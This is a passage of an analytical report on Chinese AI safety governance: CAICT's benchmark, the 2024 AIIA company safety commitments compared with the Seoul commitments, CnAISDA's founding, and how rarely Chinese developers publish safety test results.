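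The centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but CAICT had written much the same in January, that the industry had no authoritative, unified system of safety tests. The new benchmark tests for many of the same problems as CAICT's, such as hallucination, data leaks and attempts to get round safeguards. Unless the two institutes agree on questions and scoring, a company could get a good result from one and a bad result from the other, and choose which to advertise.

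## The 2024 company commitments and CAICT's place in CnAISDA

CAICT also asks companies to make public promises about safety and to report how they are keeping them. These reports are weaker evidence than tests, but they can cover matters that chatbot tests don't reveal, such as who is responsible for safety inside the firm.

### The six promises

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed AIIA's AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek and China Mobile. ByteDance took part through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Two well-known model developers, Moonshot AI and StepFun, did not sign.

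An unofficial English copy of the text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), gives some of the firms unfamiliar names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", so a quick search for either company finds nothing. The text has six clauses, under which each company promises to:

1. Put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risk from development through deployment. The company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" measures when it releases a model as open source.
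2. Have experts attack each model before its release or update. For large models, the tests should concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
3. Watch for poisoned training data, encrypt the data that the business handles, and stop the model from revealing trade secrets or users' private information.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that run the model, regularly try to break into them, and have a plan for incidents.
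5. Tell the public what the model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry, and disclose how the company governs safety.
6. Research the safety of newer technology, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The second and fifth clauses matter most to outsiders. A company promises to test its models and to be open about their limitations, but it doesn't promise to publish the test results. The text also doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release.

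CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which data sets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. Concordia AI read this as a sign of serious intent and called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. There was no binding enforcement, but companies that need CAICT's certificates or want a say in its standards have some reason to respond.

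### What the Seoul Commitments add

Seven months earlier, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies had made similar promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The organisers had approached others, according to Scott Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By early 2025 three Chinese firms had signed.

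Singer found the wording of the two texts close enough, and in places identical, to conclude that the Chinese one probably drew directly on Seoul. Both cover red-teaming, public information about a model's abilities and limits, and the use of AI to help with the world's problems. The differences are easier to see side by side:

| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
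| Red-teaming | By dedicated experts, before release or update | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific promise |
| Training and user data | Checks for poisoning, encryption, limits on access | No specific promise |
| Theft of unreleased models | No specific promise | Defences against hackers and insiders |
| Point at which a company must stop | None | Thresholds that each company sets for itself |

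Singer wrote that both sets of companies had promised red-teaming to identify severe threats. This somewhat overstates the Chinese text, whose testing clause mentions hospitals and banks but not weapons or loss of control.

The last row of the table matters most. Under the Seoul text, a company decides in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, gives examples, and explains how it chose that level. Suppose it decides that a model must not be able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If a new model can do so and no safeguard reliably prevents it, the company has promised not to deploy the model, and in the extreme not to develop it at all. Under the Chinese text, the same company would have to identify the risk and respond to it, but it could decide that a warning and a filter were enough.

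Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI and the crackdown on technology companies was still recent. That seems plausible. CAICT itself recommended more than the companies promised. Its *AI Risk Governance Report*, published the same month, advised companies to postpone or cancel a launch if they could not soon reduce a serious risk.

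Written thresholds have not achieved much in China either. Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text had fulfilled it, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Signing either text is also a poor guide to how a company performs. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments and the other two had signed at Seoul, as had Anthropic, which got the highest grade.

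### From pledge to regulation

The commitments could still matter if they show where Chinese law is heading. Singer argues that they may, citing a precedent. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and produced an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). By Singer's account, this work became a foundation for China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see next, and its 2022 rules on deepfakes. The deepfake rules required conspicuous labels on synthetic content.

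The case shows that an AIIA working group's ideas can become binding rules within two or three years. This makes sense because the participants include CAICT staff, who advise the ministry. An official who needs a draft quickly may well start from one that the big companies have already accepted.

This is still only one case, and the order of events doesn't prove that the pledge caused the rules. Regulators and CAICT may both have been responding to the same worries among senior officials. Singer's article also doesn't count how many AIIA pledges were not followed by rules. Even if the pattern holds, a law based on the 2024 text would probably require safety teams, tests and incident plans. It would not contain a threshold for stopping, because the text has none.

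Nearly two years on, the closest official successor is perhaps CAICT's risk management standard, which spells out the general promise to identify and manage risks. But the standard is only recommended, so Singer's prediction has come only partly true.

### CnAISDA and its launch in Paris

The commitments soon proved useful abroad. On 11 February 2025, CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, held its launch event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, told the audience that Chinese industry had taken the initiative on safety, and cited the commitments and the AI Safety Benchmark as examples. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) describes the network as representing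 China in dialogue and collaboration with such institutes around the world.

Just before the launch, DigiChina listed eight members: CAICT, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, like CAICT, sits under MIIT. It had done little on AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) speculates that CCID might be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

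CAICT is prominent in CnAISDA but does not run it. The network's website lists Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI research institute, among its leaders. But the address and telephone number on the site are Tsinghua's, and several of the network's best-known figures are from Tsinghua, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and some put up websites that claimed the title. Making CnAISDA a loose network spared the government from choosing among them, but it also left no one responsible for testing models on the network's behalf. Members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab run their own tests, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would take on domestic work. They expected it to have influence mainly through the standing it gives its members.

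In the second half of 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. Its resources may have grown since. Its link to the state was unclear at first, but in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, publicly confirmed that the member institutions had set it up with government support.

CnAISDA had few resources but began with ambitious positions, and its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. As a member, CAICT was therefore party to an international appeal for thresholds less than two months after it had helped to organise company commitments that contained no thresholds.

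This kind of diplomacy depends on foreigners being willing to talk. The United States made that harder in March 2025 by putting the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign organisations. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but American researchers may well prefer to avoid it. China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by scientists from many countries, highlighted the 17 companies' commitments.

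### The restatement in Shanghai and the dispute over DeepSeek

CnAISDA presented a revised version of the commitments on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compared it with the original. The first five clauses had not changed in substance. The sixth, on research, dropped its mention of agents and robots and added preventing the abuse of AI in unspecified "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh clause committed signatories to join international discussions on safety and share what they learn about managing risk.

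At the same session, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, was more specific than the text, warning that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT's 2024 risk report had barely mentioned this danger.

CAICT and AIIA also opened a website for the commitments. It listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of large models, so their joining did little to extend the commitments' coverage of frontier AI.

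Observers disagree about whether DeepSeek took part. Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. A reader called the article highly misleading, saying that the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for future work, which no company could have signed yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the first round.

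According to Concordia AI's description of the website, the five newcomers joined the original group of 17, which included DeepSeek, so nothing suggests that DeepSeek had withdrawn. In the revised text that the Chinese technology news site ITHome published, the opening lists CnAISDA's members, which are universities and institutes, as launching the commitments. A company's name could therefore be missing from the launch simply because companies didn't launch the commitments.

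If the "second round" meant the Shanghai text, it was more than a work plan, because that text changed one promise and added a seventh clause. A company that signed in December 2024 had not agreed to the new clause by doing so, and a later list that carries over its name doesn't show that it has agreed since. DeepSeek most likely remained a signatory to the original promises, but it is unclear whether it accepted the additions.

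The reader's claim about disclosure is harder to accept as it stands. The website briefly summarized 43 common practices for carrying out the original six clauses, based on material CAICT had been collecting since March. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what any individual company did. DeepSeek may have sent CAICT a full account of its safety work, but the public could not tell from the summaries whether DeepSeek had tested a particular model before releasing it.

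### How often companies publish results

The SemiAnalysis count mentioned earlier gives a better idea of what companies reveal. The California research firm looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 percent), China Economic Review reported, citing Reuters. It counted a result only if it could match it to a specific model. Only nine models (1.1 percent) had a result available by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no model-specific result.

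Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the commitments, counting ByteDance through Volcano Engine. The count measures only what companies publish. They may have run tests that they kept private, so it can't show that the seven broke their commitments.

Companies almost certainly tested many of these models, because they must run tests before they register a public chatbot. Those tests mostly cover forbidden content, so they don't replace tests of dangerous abilities. CAICT's own quarterly rounds would mostly not count either, because nobody could match a score to a release without the models' names.

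The total also covers nearly four years before the commitments existed, and it presumably counts a minor variant of a model the same as a flagship. Testing whether the commitments changed anything would require comparing releases from before and after December 2024, preferably for the most capable models alone.

Even so, 3.6 percent is very low for companies that accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" in the preamble to the commitments. A hospital that wants to install one of these models usually can't look up the model's safety test results, so it has to ask the developer, run its own tests or rely on a certificate.
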